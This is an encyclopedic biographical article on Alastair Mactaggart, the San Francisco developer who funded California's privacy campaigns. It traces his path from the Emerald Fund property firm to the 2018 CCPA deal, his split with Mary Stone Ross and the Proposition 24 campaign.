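# Alastair Mactaggart: from San Francisco property developer to privacy campaigner and regulator

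## Who is Alastair Mactaggart, and what did he do before he took up privacy?

Alastair Mactaggart is a property developer and investor in the San Francisco Bay Area who paid for and led two campaigns to give Californians legal rights over the information that companies collect about them. The first led to a state law in 2018, and the second to a ballot measure that voters approved in 2020. He founded and chairs Californians for Consumer Privacy, the campaign group that sponsored both measures, and since October 2022 he has also sat on the board of the state agency that enforces the resulting law. According to Bloomberg Law's *‘I’m Not in Tech’s Pocket’* (2023), he spent more than $9 million on the ballot campaigns. Until the mid-2010s, he worked in property development.

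### Ballot initiatives, two laws and an agency

A ballot initiative is a proposed California law that citizens put to a statewide vote by collecting enough voters' signatures. The person who formally files it is the proponent. In *Testimony of Alastair Mactaggart*, Mactaggart (2018) explained the stages of this process to a US Senate subcommittee, using his own first initiative as an example.

The proponent of a ballot measure first submits a text to the state Attorney General, which Mactaggart's group did in September 2017. Anyone interested can then comment to the Legislative Analyst's Office, the legislature's nonpartisan adviser, and both companies and privacy advocates did so. The office's suggestions impressed the group enough that it filed a second version in mid-October. The Attorney General's office then supplies an official title and summary, which the campaign received in mid-December,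 and after that the campaign can start collecting signatures. It needed at least 366,000 and gathered 629,000 between January and May 2018, and the measure qualified for the November ballot.

A proponent can still withdraw a measure at that point, under a provision that Mactaggart described in 2018 as fairly new. The withdrawal needs the proponent's signature, so legislators who dislike a measure, or who would rather write the law themselves, can offer a bill of their own in exchange for it.

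The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) came out of such a trade. The legislature passed it unanimously in June 2018, as bill AB 375, in exchange for the withdrawal of Mactaggart's first initiative. The act lets people find out what a company has collected about them and forbid the company to sell it. His second initiative, Proposition 24, the California Privacy Rights Act (CPRA), amended the CCPA and added new protections after 56 percent of voters approved it in November 2020. It also created the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA), now called CalPrivacy, which writes regulations, investigates companies and fines those that break the privacy laws. Mactaggart holds one of the five seats on the board that governs the agency. The state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, appointed him, according to *Mactaggart appointed to CPPA Board* (2022), a notice from the International Association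 of Privacy Professionals (IAPP).

### Emerald Fund

Mactaggart was in the class of 1984 at Phillips Academy, a boarding school in Andover, Massachusetts, whose magazine later profiled him in *The battle to protect privacy* (Savard, 2020). He earned a B.A. and an MBA at Harvard and made his career in San Francisco at Emerald Fund, a property development company founded in 1979.

The fullest account of that career is a short biography on the privacy association's site, IAPP's *Alastair Mactaggart*, which describes him as a partner at Emerald Fund "for the last twenty years". The biography is undated, but its account of his privacy work ends with AB 375, which it calls the most extensive consumer privacy law ever passed in the United States. It does not mention Proposition 24, so it probably dates from between mid-2018 and the end of 2020. That would mean he became a partner around the end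 of the 1990s and had been one for roughly fifteen years when he turned to privacy. His official CalPrivacy biography credits him with more than 30 years in management, real estate development and nonprofit leadership, which may include earlier years that neither biography describes.

Sources differ on his title at Emerald Fund. The privacy association's biography and a nearly identical one, the International Institute of Communications' *Alastair Mactaggart*, describe him as a partner, while the East Bay Express, an Oakland weekly, called him the firm's president in 2014. He may well have been both, since a partner owns a share of a business and a president runs it. The difference slightly affects how much of the firm's record to credit to him, and he was not its only senior figure. SPUR's *Oz Erickson*, a page from the city's urban policy association, lists Erickson, a long-standing participant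 in San Francisco planning debates, as both chairman and principal of the firm.

According to the privacy association's biography, which Mactaggart presumably supplied, he has built condominiums, apartments, shopping centers, a self-storage facility and a hotel, all in San Francisco. In the San Francisco Chamber of Commerce's *Emerald Fund*, the firm lists 37 projects with over 5,500 housing units, 420,000 square feet of offices, 400,000 square feet of shops and a 200-room luxury hotel, which it values together at more than $3 billion. Fifteen of the projects, with over 3,000 homes, are buildings it constructed from the ground up in San Francisco. These totals go back to 1979, when Mactaggart was still at school, so they don't measure his own work at the firm.

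Among the firm's buildings, according to GreenPearl's *Osborn Erickson*, a biography of its chairman, are Oceanview Village, with 378 homes, Bridgeview on Rincon Hill, with 245, and the Potrero Center, which covers 230,000 square feet. The firm later developed large apartment buildings at 333 Harrison Street, 101 Polk (162 units) and 150 Van Ness (420 units), and converted an office block at 100 Van Ness into 418 homes. The Polk and Van Ness projects, finished between March 2015 and 2018, total 1,000 homes. Mactaggart's biographies do not single out any of these buildings as his.

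Emerald Fund describes its specialty as dense infill near public transport, which in practice means fitting several hundred households onto a plot in a built-up neighborhood. The Harrison Street building, for example, has 326 apartments on 1.24 acres, according to David Baker Architects' *Rincon Green*. Of these, 307 are studios or one-bedroom units. The building sits over a two-level garage, next to a new public park. The architects date its completion to 2013, but Erickson's biography gives 2011.

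The firm is still in business. The Real Deal, a property news outlet, reported in January 2024 that Emerald Fund and a partner planned about 450 homes on a former college campus in Oakland, and that October that Emerald had paused the project. It is unclear whether Mactaggart still has a post there. Neither report's headline names him, and his official biography, as CalPrivacy published it in August 2026, mentions real estate development but not Emerald Fund or any current position in a property company.

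### Oakland and REO Homes

By the time the privacy association wrote its biography of him, Mactaggart was investing throughout the Bay Area, "with a strong focus currently on Oakland", the poorer and cheaper city across the bay from San Francisco. Emerald Fund already had a stake in two downtown Oakland buildings of luxury apartments and condominiums, the Ellington and the Essex.

He also invested in a very different kind of Oakland housing. In April 2014 the journalist Darwin BondGraham published an investigation of Neill Sullivan in the East Bay Express. Sullivan was a San Francisco investor whose company, REO Homes, had bought large numbers of foreclosed houses, mainly in West Oakland. The passage on his backers survives in *Neill Sullivan / REO Homes*, a page by the Anti-Eviction Mapping Project, an activist group that documents evictions. BondGraham listed four investors named in a September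 2008 securities filing, including Thomas Steyer, the founder of the hedge fund Farallon Capital, and then identified Mactaggart as "another investor behind Sullivan".

The business worked because of the foreclosure crisis that began in 2008. Owners who could not keep up their mortgage payments lost their houses, prices collapsed, and buyers with cash could get houses for a fraction of their recent prices. Sullivan's first known purchase, in February 2008, was a West Oakland duplex for $185,000; the previous owner had paid $600,000 for it two years earlier. Investors bought 42 percent of the 10,508 Oakland homes that went into foreclosure between January 2007 and October 2011, according to a finding by the Urban Strategies Council, a nonprofit think tank, reported by NBC Bay Area. Many of the buyers then rented out the houses for well above what a family would have paid on a mortgage for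 the same property.

The Urban Strategies Council ranked REO Homes as Oakland's second largest foreclosure investor, according to passages from BondGraham's article quoted in Oakland Wiki's *Neill Sullivan*. In the same passages, BondGraham counted about 270 Oakland parcels held by Sullivan's companies. The Anti-Eviction Mapping Project later counted at least 356 of their properties in Alameda County, with 688 homes, from 2008 to 2017.

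This establishes little about Mactaggart's role. BondGraham named him as an investor, not a manager, without giving the amount or date of his investment or a comment from him. BondGraham also cited a securities filing for the other four but not for him. The mapping project has counted 357 eviction notices served by Sullivan's company, REO Homes, in Oakland Rent Board records, but BondGraham does not report that Mactaggart helped choose the houses, set the rents or remove tenants. Investors in a private fund put up capital for a share of the return and usually have no say in such decisions. One could still hold a landlord's investors partly responsible for how it treats its tenants, but that judgment would apply equally to Steyer and the others.

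### The hospital board

Mactaggart volunteered for many years on the board of California Pacific Medical Center, a nonprofit hospital group in San Francisco. According to his biography, his time there culminated in 2014 in "the approval and construction of two major new hospitals" in the city. He also chaired the board of the Sutter Physicians Foundation, which was attached to the medical center.

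It is hard to judge how much Mactaggart contributed to the approval, because a hospital board has many members and the biography does not describe his part in the work. Still, a developer is an obvious choice for a board that wants to build. The hospitals were large construction projects in a city where he had built for years, and their sponsor had to win over public authorities before work could start. The episode is also the clearest case before 2015 of Mactaggart giving time to a long public project with no evident profit for himself.

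Mactaggart also served on the boards of Room to Read, which promotes children's literacy, and the YMCA in San Francisco's Mission district. He later joined two Harvard committees, one of them for the Harvard College Fund.

### His position in 2015

Mactaggart had made enough money in property to pay for a statewide campaign himself, which was probably the most important thing he brought to privacy. Collecting several hundred thousand signatures is expensive, and most people with an idea for a law must first persuade a union, an industry or a foundation to pay. He could start without asking anyone for money and decide for himself when to stop.

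Property development had also given him practice in bargaining, because a developer in the Bay Area spends much of his time asking public bodies for permission. The applicant usually asks for more than the minimum, hears the objections, concedes something and gets a vote. The plan for the Oakland campus shows this pattern, though it came later and no account ties him to it personally. According to *Emerald Fund*, on the housing-project site SF YIMBY, Emerald Fund and its partner took a reduced plan to the city's Planning Commission, with 448 homes, down from the 510 they had earlier proposed, and with the old Treadwell Estate and its carriage house preserved. Somebody who has worked that way for fifteen years will not find it strange to file an initiative, take comments from its opponents and file it again, or to give up part of a measure in return for a law.

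He had no comparable preparation in privacy. His degrees were a B.A. and an MBA, and none of his biographies lists a job in technology, law or privacy advocacy. On the CalPrivacy board, where he now sits, the other four members all have law degrees, and three of them had worked on technology or data privacy before they joined. A conversation with a Google engineer prompted him to start, and he then had to learn the field. By his own testimony, he spent the 18 months from January 2016 on research, meeting with dozens of legal and technical experts, and with businesses and privacy advocates.

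Mactaggart later used his business background to defend the CCPA. In October 2018, he told senators that the law was not anti-business because it was "written and proposed by businesspeople".

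## How did a property developer come to write a privacy law?

Mactaggart was looking for a project before he settled on privacy. He stepped back from full-time development in 2013 after a couple of very good deals, according to American Banker's *Bankroller of California privacy law warns opponents will gut it*, a Bloomberg News article from the summer of 2018. He talked over possible causes with Rick Arney, a neighbor who worked in finance. Climate change, nuclear weapons and education reform seemed too hard or already had plenty of experts working on them. Privacy seemed manageable, and he had been thinking about it since a conversation with a Google engineer.

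### The engineer's warning

Mactaggart has described that conversation many times, and the details vary. In Gizmodo's *California Has 48 Hours to Pass This Privacy Bill or Else* (June 2018), it takes place at a cocktail party, and the engineer says people would be "really freaked out" if they knew how much Google knew about them. In CalMatters' *How did California's new law come about?*, it takes place at a dinner party. In IAPP's *California ballot initiative*, an interview from before the June 2018 deal, it takes place at a social event, and Mactaggart adds that he had expected reassurance, like a pilot telling a nervous flyer that the dangerous part ended when they reached the airport. The engineer's word is "terrified" in PBS's *Alastair Mactaggart on Data Privacy Laws* (2019) and "horrified" in CNN's *The unlikely activist behind the nation’s toughest privacy law isn’t done yet* (2019).

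In every account, Mactaggart asked someone who worked at Google about privacy, and the engineer told him that people would be alarmed by how much the company knew. The details vary about as much as one would expect when someone retells a party conversation for years. But Mactaggart is the only source for nearly all of it. None of these accounts names the engineer or includes the engineer's version, and Bloomberg's reporter was already calling the story an "oft-repeated anecdote" in 2018.

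Mactaggart told PBS that he could use freedom of information law to find out what the government held on him, but had no such right against a company. He thought someone should do something about that, and a couple of weeks later it occurred to him that he might do it himself. He told CNN that the idea of using a ballot initiative came to him in the shower. Kashmir Hill, a reporter who followed the campaign from March 2018, wrote in Jezebel that Mactaggart and Arney came up with the initiative on walks around their neighborhood, which could also be true.

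Mactaggart's choice of a ballot initiative mattered because the legislature had a poor record on privacy. A 2003 California law, Shine the Light, was supposed to let people ask which companies had received their information, but Gizmodo found that a company could avoid answering by adding a clause to its privacy policy. In 2013, a bill to strengthen such rights died in committee after the technology industry opposed it. Steve Peace, a former state senator, tried a privacy initiative the same year but dropped it when the state's legislative analyst projected large public costs. Another privacy bill stalled in 2017. With an initiative, Mactaggart could bypass the legislature if he was willing to pay for the signatures.

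### What the initiative asked for

Californians for Consumer Privacy (2020) names Alastair Mactaggart, Celine Mactaggart and Arney as its founders in 2016. Mary Stone Ross, a lawyer and former CIA analyst, soon joined them and became the group's president. The technologist Ashkan Soltani helped revise the text in the fall of 2017. Mactaggart left his name off the first filing that September, but a letter of October 2, included with *The Consumer Right to Privacy Act of 2018* (Mactaggart, 2017), added him as a proponent. He later told Hill that a multimillionaire's name would have drawn attention, and that omitting it gave the group extra months before its opponents attacked.

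The initiative had three main parts:

- **A right to know.** People could ask a company what categories of information it had collected about them and who had bought it. The company would have 45 days to answer.
- **A right to say no.** People could tell a company to stop selling their information, through a link on its homepage labeled "Do not sell my personal information."
- **Penalties for careless security.** People could sue a company that failed to protect their information from a breach.

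The measure also barred companies from charging people more or giving them worse service for using these rights. Mactaggart told IAPP that without such a rule, big companies would coerce their customers into agreeing to the sale of their data. The measure applied to businesses that had more than $50 million in annual revenue, sold the data of at least 100,000 people or devices a year, or made half their revenue from such sales.

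Under this design, a company could sell a person's information until that person objected. According to Soltani, in The Markup's *Tech on the Ballot* (2020), Mactaggart had first wanted an opt-in rule, under which a company would need permission before selling anything. Experts persuaded him that such a rule could run into the First Amendment, which protects free speech. In his Senate testimony, Mactaggart gave practical reasons for not copying European law, which he described as requiring consent before a company even collects data. He argued that most people would click "I agree" for a company as familiar as Google but might refuse a newcomer, so a consent rule could protect large companies from competition.

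Mactaggart objected to the constant tracking of people's searches, locations, apps and companions, which gave companies a file they could use to predict what people would do. He did not object to all advertising. On PBS he distinguished contextual advertising, which depends on what a person is reading, from behavioral advertising, which depends on a record of what that person has done. He said nobody minds seeing an advertisement for Air New Zealand while reading an article about New Zealand. He also pointed out that US health privacy law covers what patients tell their doctors but not what a fitness tracker records about them.

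The initiative was narrower than this complaint. In KQED's *Do Not Sell My Personal Information*, an NPR report from 2018, Mactaggart acknowledged that Facebook and Google could still collect their users' data and use it to target advertisements. They would only have to stop passing it on when a user objected. Justin Brookman of Consumers Union, which backed the measure, called it "actually pretty modest". Robert Callahan of the Internet Association, a trade group whose members included Google and Facebook, objected that a company could owe thousands of dollars per violation even if it had harmed no one. He also called it "irresponsible and dangerous" to propose such a law without public vetting.

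### Paying for it

Mactaggart paid for almost all of the campaign himself. Published figures for his spending differ, mostly because they cover different dates. On April 6, 2018, CalMatters' *Facebook—Even as it Apologizes for Scandal—Funds Campaign to Block* put it at $1.7 million, while Hill gives $2 million for the same month. *Real estate mogul champions California privacy measure as tech battle brews* (Swift, 2018) put it at $3.3 million by June 5. The most precise figures come from campaign finance records, which Ballotpedia's *California Consumer Personal Information Disclosure and Sale Initiative (2018)* summarizes up to June 28. They show that Mactaggart contributed $3 million of the $3.05 million raised, including $300,000 in services rather than cash. About $1 million went to firms that collected signatures. It is unclear why Swift's figure is higher, though Mactaggart may have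 paid some bills outside the committee.

Mactaggart had not meant to pay for everything. He told Bloomberg that a cousin gave $49,000 and a few other people gave smaller sums, which totaled less than $5,000 according to the campaign's records. Even Oz Erickson, his uncle and longtime business partner, thought the campaign was "a pipe dream".

Mactaggart had enough money to reach the ballot, but an election campaign would cost far more, so he approached billionaires who he thought might share his views. He told PBS that one liked the idea but said he could never support it because the technology companies were powerful enough to hurt his business. The man then asked how Mactaggart's own business was doing. Mactaggart left the meeting thinking that no law would stop the companies from removing his buildings from the internet so that apartment hunters couldn't find them. He thought they probably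 wouldn't risk it, but the possibility scared him. Mactaggart is the only source for this story, too, and he did not name the billionaire.

The opposition organized as the Committee to Protect California Jobs, which the California Chamber of Commerce sponsored. Google, Facebook, AT&T, Comcast, Verizon and two car industry groups each gave $200,000, and Amazon and Microsoft gave almost as much. By late June the committee had raised $2.15 million and spent $1.28 million, less than half of what Mactaggart's side had spent. But its donors could afford far more. Political consultants told him to expect a campaign of up to $100 million, including attacks on him personally, and he knew he could not match it.

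### The bargain

The Cambridge Analytica scandal broke while Mactaggart's campaign was collecting signatures. The political consulting firm, which had worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, had obtained data on as many as 87 million Facebook users. Most of them had never used the quiz app that collected the data but were friends of people who had. Mactaggart's campaign hand-delivered a letter asking Facebook to stop fighting the initiative. On April 11, the week Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified before Congress, the company said it would stop funding the campaign against the initiative. Mactaggart welcomed this as the end of Facebook's opposition, but a spokesman for the opposing campaign said the company was still against the measure, according to CalMatters' *Facebook to stop spending money against California privacy measure* (2018). Mactaggart told Bloomberg that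 Zuckerberg's testimony had been worth "a lot of advertising dollars" to his side.

In early May the campaign submitted its signatures. *CA Consumer Privacy Act Submits 625,000 Signatures* (Powers, 2018) gives the total as 625,000 rather than 629,000. Around the same time, state senator Robert Hertzberg contacted Mactaggart's campaign manager and arranged a meeting. Hertzberg proposed that Mactaggart withdraw the initiative in exchange for a privacy law he could accept. Mactaggart agreed to talk but did not expect it to work, because he thought the companies had more power in the legislature than he did. People had also warned him about bills that pass just before a deadline with amendments that nobody has time to read.

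Hertzberg and Assemblymember Ed Chau started from the initiative's text. They asked companies what they would change, what they could accept and what would make them walk away. The legislators then sent a draft to Mactaggart, who marked what he would accept with his lawyer and sent it back. He told IAPP that he did not want to negotiate with "a whole bunch of tech companies", so he dealt only with the legislature. Critics later complained that the law was rushed. Hertzberg replied that the talks had taken a number of months, which is hard to reconcile with Mactaggart's recollection that Hertzberg first approached him around May.

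The two sides reached a deal on June 21, according to a chronology that the security expert Bruce Schneier quotes in *Another California Data Privacy Law* (Schneier). The initiative qualified for the ballot on June 25, and Mactaggart had until June 28 to withdraw it. He had promised to do so only if the bill passed first. Under a condition in the California Legislature's *The California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018* (2018), the bill would take effect only if he withdrew the initiative, so neither side could get what it wanted and then back out.

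Mactaggart spent three days in Sacramento, the state capital, telling legislators why he thought the deal was a good one. On the third day, June 28, both houses passed AB 375 with no votes against it. Governor Jerry Brown signed it the same day, and the proponents withdrew the initiative, though Ross did so reluctantly.

The Senate Commerce Committee's *Consumer Data Privacy* (2025), the printed record of a hearing that October, shows Mactaggart telling US senators that the law had passed without a no vote because privacy "is not a partisan issue". The legislators had a more pressing reason to vote yes, because if voters had passed the initiative, changing it would have taken two-thirds of both houses by one account, or 70 percent by another. Hannah-Beth Jackson, who chaired the state senate's judiciary committee, called the vote "a Hobson's choice" and said that the legislature would otherwise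 be helpless. Chris Hoofnagle, a Berkeley law professor who had advised on the initiative, thought that the promise of later amendments also made it easy to vote yes. Because the threat of the initiative worked so well, the unanimous vote is weak evidence of how much the legislators cared about privacy.

### What he gave up and what he kept

The right to know and the right to stop sales both survived. Several other terms changed, some of them in consumers' favor.

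| | Initiative | AB 375 |
|---|---|---|
| Information a person can see | Categories of data, and the names of buyers | The data itself, but only categories of buyers |
| Deletion | No right | A right to delete data the person supplied |
| Sale of children's data | Permission needed under age 13 | Permission needed under age 16 |
| Charging more for privacy | Banned | Allowed, if the difference reflects the value of the data |
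| Revenue above which the law covers a business | $50 million | $25 million |
| Private lawsuits | For almost any violation | For data breaches only |

The biggest concession was dropping the general private right of action, a person's right to sue a company that breaks the law. Under the initiative, people could have sued over almost any violation, for $1,000 or more each time, without proving harm. Leigh Freund, head of the NAI, an advertising technology trade group, calculated that a breach of 100,000 records could cost a company $100 million. Brookman thought this unrealistic because courts limit penalties that are out of proportion to the offense. Mactaggart recalled that many people in the industry told him they could accept most of the initiative but hated this part.

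AB 375 allowed private suits only over data breaches, for $100 to $750 per violation. By Freund's calculation, the same breach would cost $10 million to $75 million. The state Attorney General enforced everything else. After giving a company 30 days to fix the problem, the Attorney General could seek up to $2,500 per violation, or $7,500 for an intentional one. If a company ignored a request to stop selling someone's data, that person could complain to the state but could not sue.

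Mactaggart said he preferred the bill to his own initiative. "I've been negotiating deals for 25 years. This is what I do," he told Hill, adding that the country's problem was that nobody wanted to compromise. He regarded private lawsuits as a means of enforcement and thought the Attorney General could enforce the law instead. He also valued a principle that had survived the talks: breaking the law counts as a harm in itself, so nobody has to prove damages.

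Hill judged the bill "definitely weaker" than the initiative. Ross agreed, and not only because of the lawsuits. The initiative had covered sharing data for commercial purposes as well as selling it. Ross argued that most companies share data rather than sell it, so a narrower definition would miss much of the bad behavior. Schneier called the law "a lesson in missed opportunities" and could not see why the campaign had accepted the compromise. Techdirt, a technology news site, complained instead that Mactaggart had forced an "undercooked" law on the state.

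The critics have the stronger argument on enforcement. By October 2019 Mactaggart himself was telling PBS that the Attorney General's office was set up to be "a cop, not a regulator", and he was proposing a new agency to enforce the law. His case is stronger on the rights themselves, since people could now see and delete their data and the law covered smaller companies. Schneier's question also has an answer. The initiative was polling at 80 percent or more, but it had not yet faced the expensive campaign that Mactaggart feared, and losing in November would have left him with nothing.

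Because he accepted a bill, the legislature could later weaken the law by an ordinary majority vote. He told IAPP that he could live with that risk, and told Bloomberg that he was open to going back to the ballot if legislators weakened the law before it took effect in 2020.

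## Who worked with him, and why did he and Mary Stone Ross end on opposite sides?

In April 2018 the reporter Kashmir Hill had lunch with Mactaggart, Rick Arney and Mary Stone Ross, the three people running Californians for Consumer Privacy. Hill recalled in Jezebel that August that they finished each other's sentences and all ordered the same sushi roll. By then Ross was no longer in the group, and in 2020 she led the campaign against Mactaggart's second initiative.

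### Arney, Ross and the others

Arney had worked in finance for more than two decades. After business school, he had also worked in the California legislature, analyzing the cost of proposed laws, according to the biographies on the Californians for Consumer Privacy website.

Arney's story of how the campaign began differs from Mactaggart's. Salvador (2021), in *The Story of the CCPA*, wrote up a talk that Arney gave to the staff of DataGrail, a privacy software company. Arney said he was having drinks with his friend Mactaggart and described how someone had cloned his tax return and claimed it. By the end of the conversation they were wondering whether they could create a law. This version does not mention the Google engineer. Both stories may be true, but Arney's makes the idea a joint one. He also recalled that their first poll found 88 percent support. He regarded 90 percent as the ceiling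 for any measure and thought opponents would struggle to wear down a lead that large.

Ross studied at Yale and at the University of Virginia's law school, and joined the CIA in 2006, where she gathered intelligence on Russian spies in Cuba and Venezuela. In 2009 she moved to the staff of the House Intelligence Committee, which oversees the spy agencies. There she knew about the secret collection of Americans' phone and email records that Edward Snowden later exposed. In a 2019 opinion piece, *The CCPA needs clarification*, Ross called companies' data collection "many times more intrusive" than that program and said it had very little oversight.

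Ross met Mactaggart through friends in March 2016, and he asked her to help with the research and drafting as a lawyer. She was the group's paid, full-time president, while he and Arney took no pay. According to IAPP, she did most of the work on the first draft. She also spoke for the campaign in public. On April 9, 2018, she drove to Facebook's headquarters with a letter asking Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer, to support the measure, and a man at the front desk refused to take it. She had already emailed the letter and did not expect to see Sandberg, but a reporter from KQED (2018) was there to cover the visit.

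Ashkan Soltani had the technical knowledge that the others lacked. He had worked on The Wall Street Journal's investigations of online tracking and The Washington Post's Pulitzer-winning coverage of the Snowden documents, then served as chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. Mactaggart filed the first draft in 2017 and hired Soltani as a consultant after several readers pointed out practical problems with it. The rules allowed three weeks for revisions. Soltani told The Markup that he was traveling in his van at the time and remembered editing the text in a national park. He did not hear from Mactaggart again until the following summer.

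Robin Swanson, a political consultant with more than 20 years' experience in Washington and Sacramento, managed the campaign. Celine Mactaggart, a co-founder, works for nonprofits, mainly on health care and women's advancement. Her most visible role was signing the official argument for Proposition 24 in the state's 2020 voter guide.

### The quarrel over credit

In August 2018 The New York Times Magazine ran an 8,500-word cover story about the "unlikely activists" behind the new law. According to Hill's report in Jezebel, the story centered on Mactaggart, Arney and Soltani and did not mention Ross. That night she wrote to its author, Nicholas Confessore, and his editors to complain that they had credited three men with her work. The magazine's deputy research chief reviewed the piece and found no factual errors that needed correcting.

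Ross told Hill that her relationship with Mactaggart had soured in the months before the law passed, because he wanted her to do less with the press and less fundraising among well-known technology figures. She told IAPP that the three had always said they would go through the legislature if they could get 90 percent of what they wanted, and that the group's bylaws obliged her to sign the initiative's withdrawal if the others outvoted her. They outvoted her in a heated phone call in late June, and she signed.

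The law passed on a Thursday. On Sunday Mactaggart emailed Ross to thank her for her work and tell her that her email account would close the following Friday, but she could not log in on Monday morning. The group also took her name and biography off its website. Ross said the men had been able to "rewrite history to write me out of it".

Mactaggart said that Ross had been a paid employee carrying out his idea, and that her early contributions mattered less than she thought. He also said that the article was about how the bill passed, and that she had not supported the bill. Ross says she still favored a legislative solution at that stage. According to Mactaggart, she was the official proponent only to keep his name off the first filing. Swanson called her "an important part of the campaign team" whose role changed when she rejected the compromise. Confessore's explanation was that "she was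 a staffer, not a principal".

Ross had one of three votes on whether to abandon the project, which a staffer does not usually have, although Mactaggart supplied nearly all the money and handled the final negotiation. Her salary doesn't explain why the magazine left her out, since it included Soltani, a paid consultant who said he had come in for a three-week revision. A technology entrepreneur who advised the group on possible donors and did not want to be named told Hill that Ross was "so instrumental all along the way". Hill, who disclosed a friendship with Soltani, concluded that Ross "at least warranted a mention".

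The Californians for Consumer Privacy website still has no entry for Ross, though it lists both Mactaggarts, Arney, Swanson and even the press secretary.

### Why Mactaggart went back to the ballot

In 2018 Mactaggart chose to go through the legislature, while Ross wanted to keep the ballot initiative. By 2020 they had switched positions, largely because they drew different lessons from 2019.

The CCPA was not due to take effect until January 2020, which gave companies a year and a half to lobby for changes. In June 2019 Ross told the New York State Senate (2019) that more than 20 bills to weaken the law were moving through the California legislature. Most failed, but insurers and the car industry won exemptions. Soltani, whom Mactaggart brought back to help, told The Markup about a tiny amendment that one very large technology company nearly slipped through. It looked reasonable, but closer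 analysis showed it would exempt companies that both deal with people directly and collect data about them through other businesses. Soltani said Mactaggart began to realize that fighting such amendments would take up the rest of his life.

He had also come to see a serious flaw in the law. Passing data to a "service provider", such as a cloud storage company, does not count as selling it, so a business's customers cannot object. According to the Los Angeles Times' *With Prop. 24, California is trying to rewrite the rules* (2020), online advertising continued largely as before because companies could sign contracts describing their work as a service. Others said that they only shared data, as Ross had warned in 2018 they would.

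Mactaggart announced a second initiative in September 2019. He told CNN that he wanted to build a moat around the CCPA. Hertzberg, who had proposed the 2018 deal, helped him draft the new initiative.

### What Proposition 24 added

The new measure, 52 pages long, created a category of "sensitive" personal information that included health, race, religion, sexual orientation, private messages and precise location. People could tell a business to limit its use of such data. Location counted as precise if it placed someone within 1,850 feet, about a third of a mile. AdExchanger's *The Privacy Advocate That Brought You The CCPA* reported at the time that the first version would have required companies to get permission before selling sensitive data. The final text was less strict and left it to people to object.

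People could also correct false information and stop companies from sharing their data for advertising based on their activity across websites. Businesses lost their 30-day grace period for fixing violations, and the maximum fine for violations involving children tripled to $7,500. But the law no longer covered some businesses, because those it covered only for handling many people's data now had to reach 100,000 consumers or households a year instead of 50,000.

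A new agency would take over most of the enforcement, with at least $10 million a year in funding. The Attorney General's office was spending about $4.5 million on the CCPA, according to *California’s Proposition 24*, an analysis by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group. The measure also called for regulations giving people rights over automated decisions, including a right to opt out.

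The moat was a limit on how legislators could amend the law. In slides he presented to the California State Assembly (2020), Mactaggart explained that they could change it by a simple majority, but only if their amendments did not "compromise or weaken consumer privacy". Amendments that weakened it would need voters' approval.

The campaign submitted 930,983 signatures in May 2020 and needed 623,212 valid ones. The measure still nearly missed the ballot because counties had until June 26 to check a random sample, one day after the deadline for qualifying. The campaign sued the Secretary of State, and a judge ordered the counties to finish by June 25, according to Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 24, Consumer Personal Information Law and Agency Initiative (2020)*. Based on the sample, an estimated 722,000 signatures were valid.

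### A split among privacy advocates

At an Assembly hearing that June, the legislator Buffy Wicks asked Mactaggart why he had accepted only about seven of 45 changes proposed by consumer groups. "I'm a big 'perfect is the enemy of the good' person," he answered, according to Techwire's *Proposed Privacy Initiative Could Tighten On Business, Cost State Money*. He wanted a law he could get passed and that would last. Ross told the same hearing that the measure was "a watered-down, hobbled sequel" to the first initiative. IAPP reported that she argued it had taken an initiative to make the legislature act in 2018, but it had worked, and elected officials could now negotiate any improvements.

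In July Ross became president of a committee opposing Proposition 24. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the Consumer Federation of California and the League of Women Voters of California also opposed it. Common Sense Media, Consumer Watchdog and the Berkeley law professor Chris Hoofnagle supported it. EPIC and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, took no side. CalMatters (2020) put a "personal feud" between Ross and Mactaggart at the center of the fight. He told its reporter that he was "gobsmacked" by her opposition. But the ACLU, which had no such history with him, also thought the measure would leave Californians worse off.

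One of Ross's main objections concerned service providers. Stoller (2020), in *MacTaggart Pushes CCPA Initiative With Former Allies Against Him*, reported her view that the new definition would give technology companies "carte blanche" with people's data. Mactaggart replied that it explicitly barred service providers from using the data outside their work for the client. Ross had identified a real weakness, but "carte blanche" overstated it. Consumer Reports, which had criticized the measure in June but later endorsed it, agreed with opponents that service providers would gain an explicit right to combine data from different clients. But it also found that advertising companies could no longer use the service provider label to get around a person's opt-out, which was the abuse that had most damaged the CCPA.

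Ross also wanted to give the Attorney General more money instead of creating an agency, and to let local prosecutors help enforce the law. The funding proposal is hard to reconcile with her statement to New York's senators a year earlier that the Attorney General's office expected to bring only three cases a year even with more resources. Proposition 24 would also let local prosecutors enforce the law, according to EPIC.

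The opponents had a stronger case about paying for privacy. Proposition 24 still let businesses charge more for privacy, as the CCPA had, and expressly protected store loyalty programs. Jacob Snow of the ACLU feared that poorer people would give up their privacy to save money. EFF thought the measure would make this problem worse, while Consumer Reports thought it changed little. Neither group defended the practice, and Mactaggart's first initiative had included a ban on it.

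He also left out the general right to sue. He told the Los Angeles Times that he felt bound by his 2018 bargain with the legislature, saying "I figure we had a deal." That argument is odd because he was asking voters to rewrite much of the rest of the bargain. Soltani gave a more practical reason. He told The Markup that such a right was "essentially nuclear for the companies" and that he doubted any legislature would ever pass it. EFF countered that no agency would have the resources to pursue every violation.

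The technology industry spent nothing on either side. Ross took this as a sign that the companies had got what they wanted in private talks with Mactaggart, though she had also hoped that they would help pay for her campaign. Mactaggart did not deny talking to them. He told Stoller that he had consulted businesses and academics, and said, "I consider it a feature, not a bug." CalMatters suggested that companies had stayed out because they learned in 2018 how bad it looked to fight a privacy measure. An advertising trade group said the pandemic had left its members short of money. The lack of spending is consistent with all three explanations, so it is poor evidence for any of them.

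### The result, and where they went next

Mactaggart provided $6.5 million of the $6.55 million raised for Proposition 24, according to Ballotpedia, and about $4.4 million was spent on collecting signatures. The two committees against it raised $34,440. Most of the newspaper editorial boards that Ballotpedia lists recommended a no vote, several because they thought the legislature should handle the subject.

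Voters approved it by 9,384,625 to 7,305,431, or 56 percent, far below the 88 percent that Mactaggart's group had reported from a June poll. Campaign polls tend to overstate support, but support also seems to have fallen a long way even though the opponents had almost no money. This makes his caution in 2018, when he feared a far richer opposition, look more reasonable. Snow, for the ACLU of Northern California, said the measure had passed "despite its deep flaws" and that voters now expected the legislature to do more.

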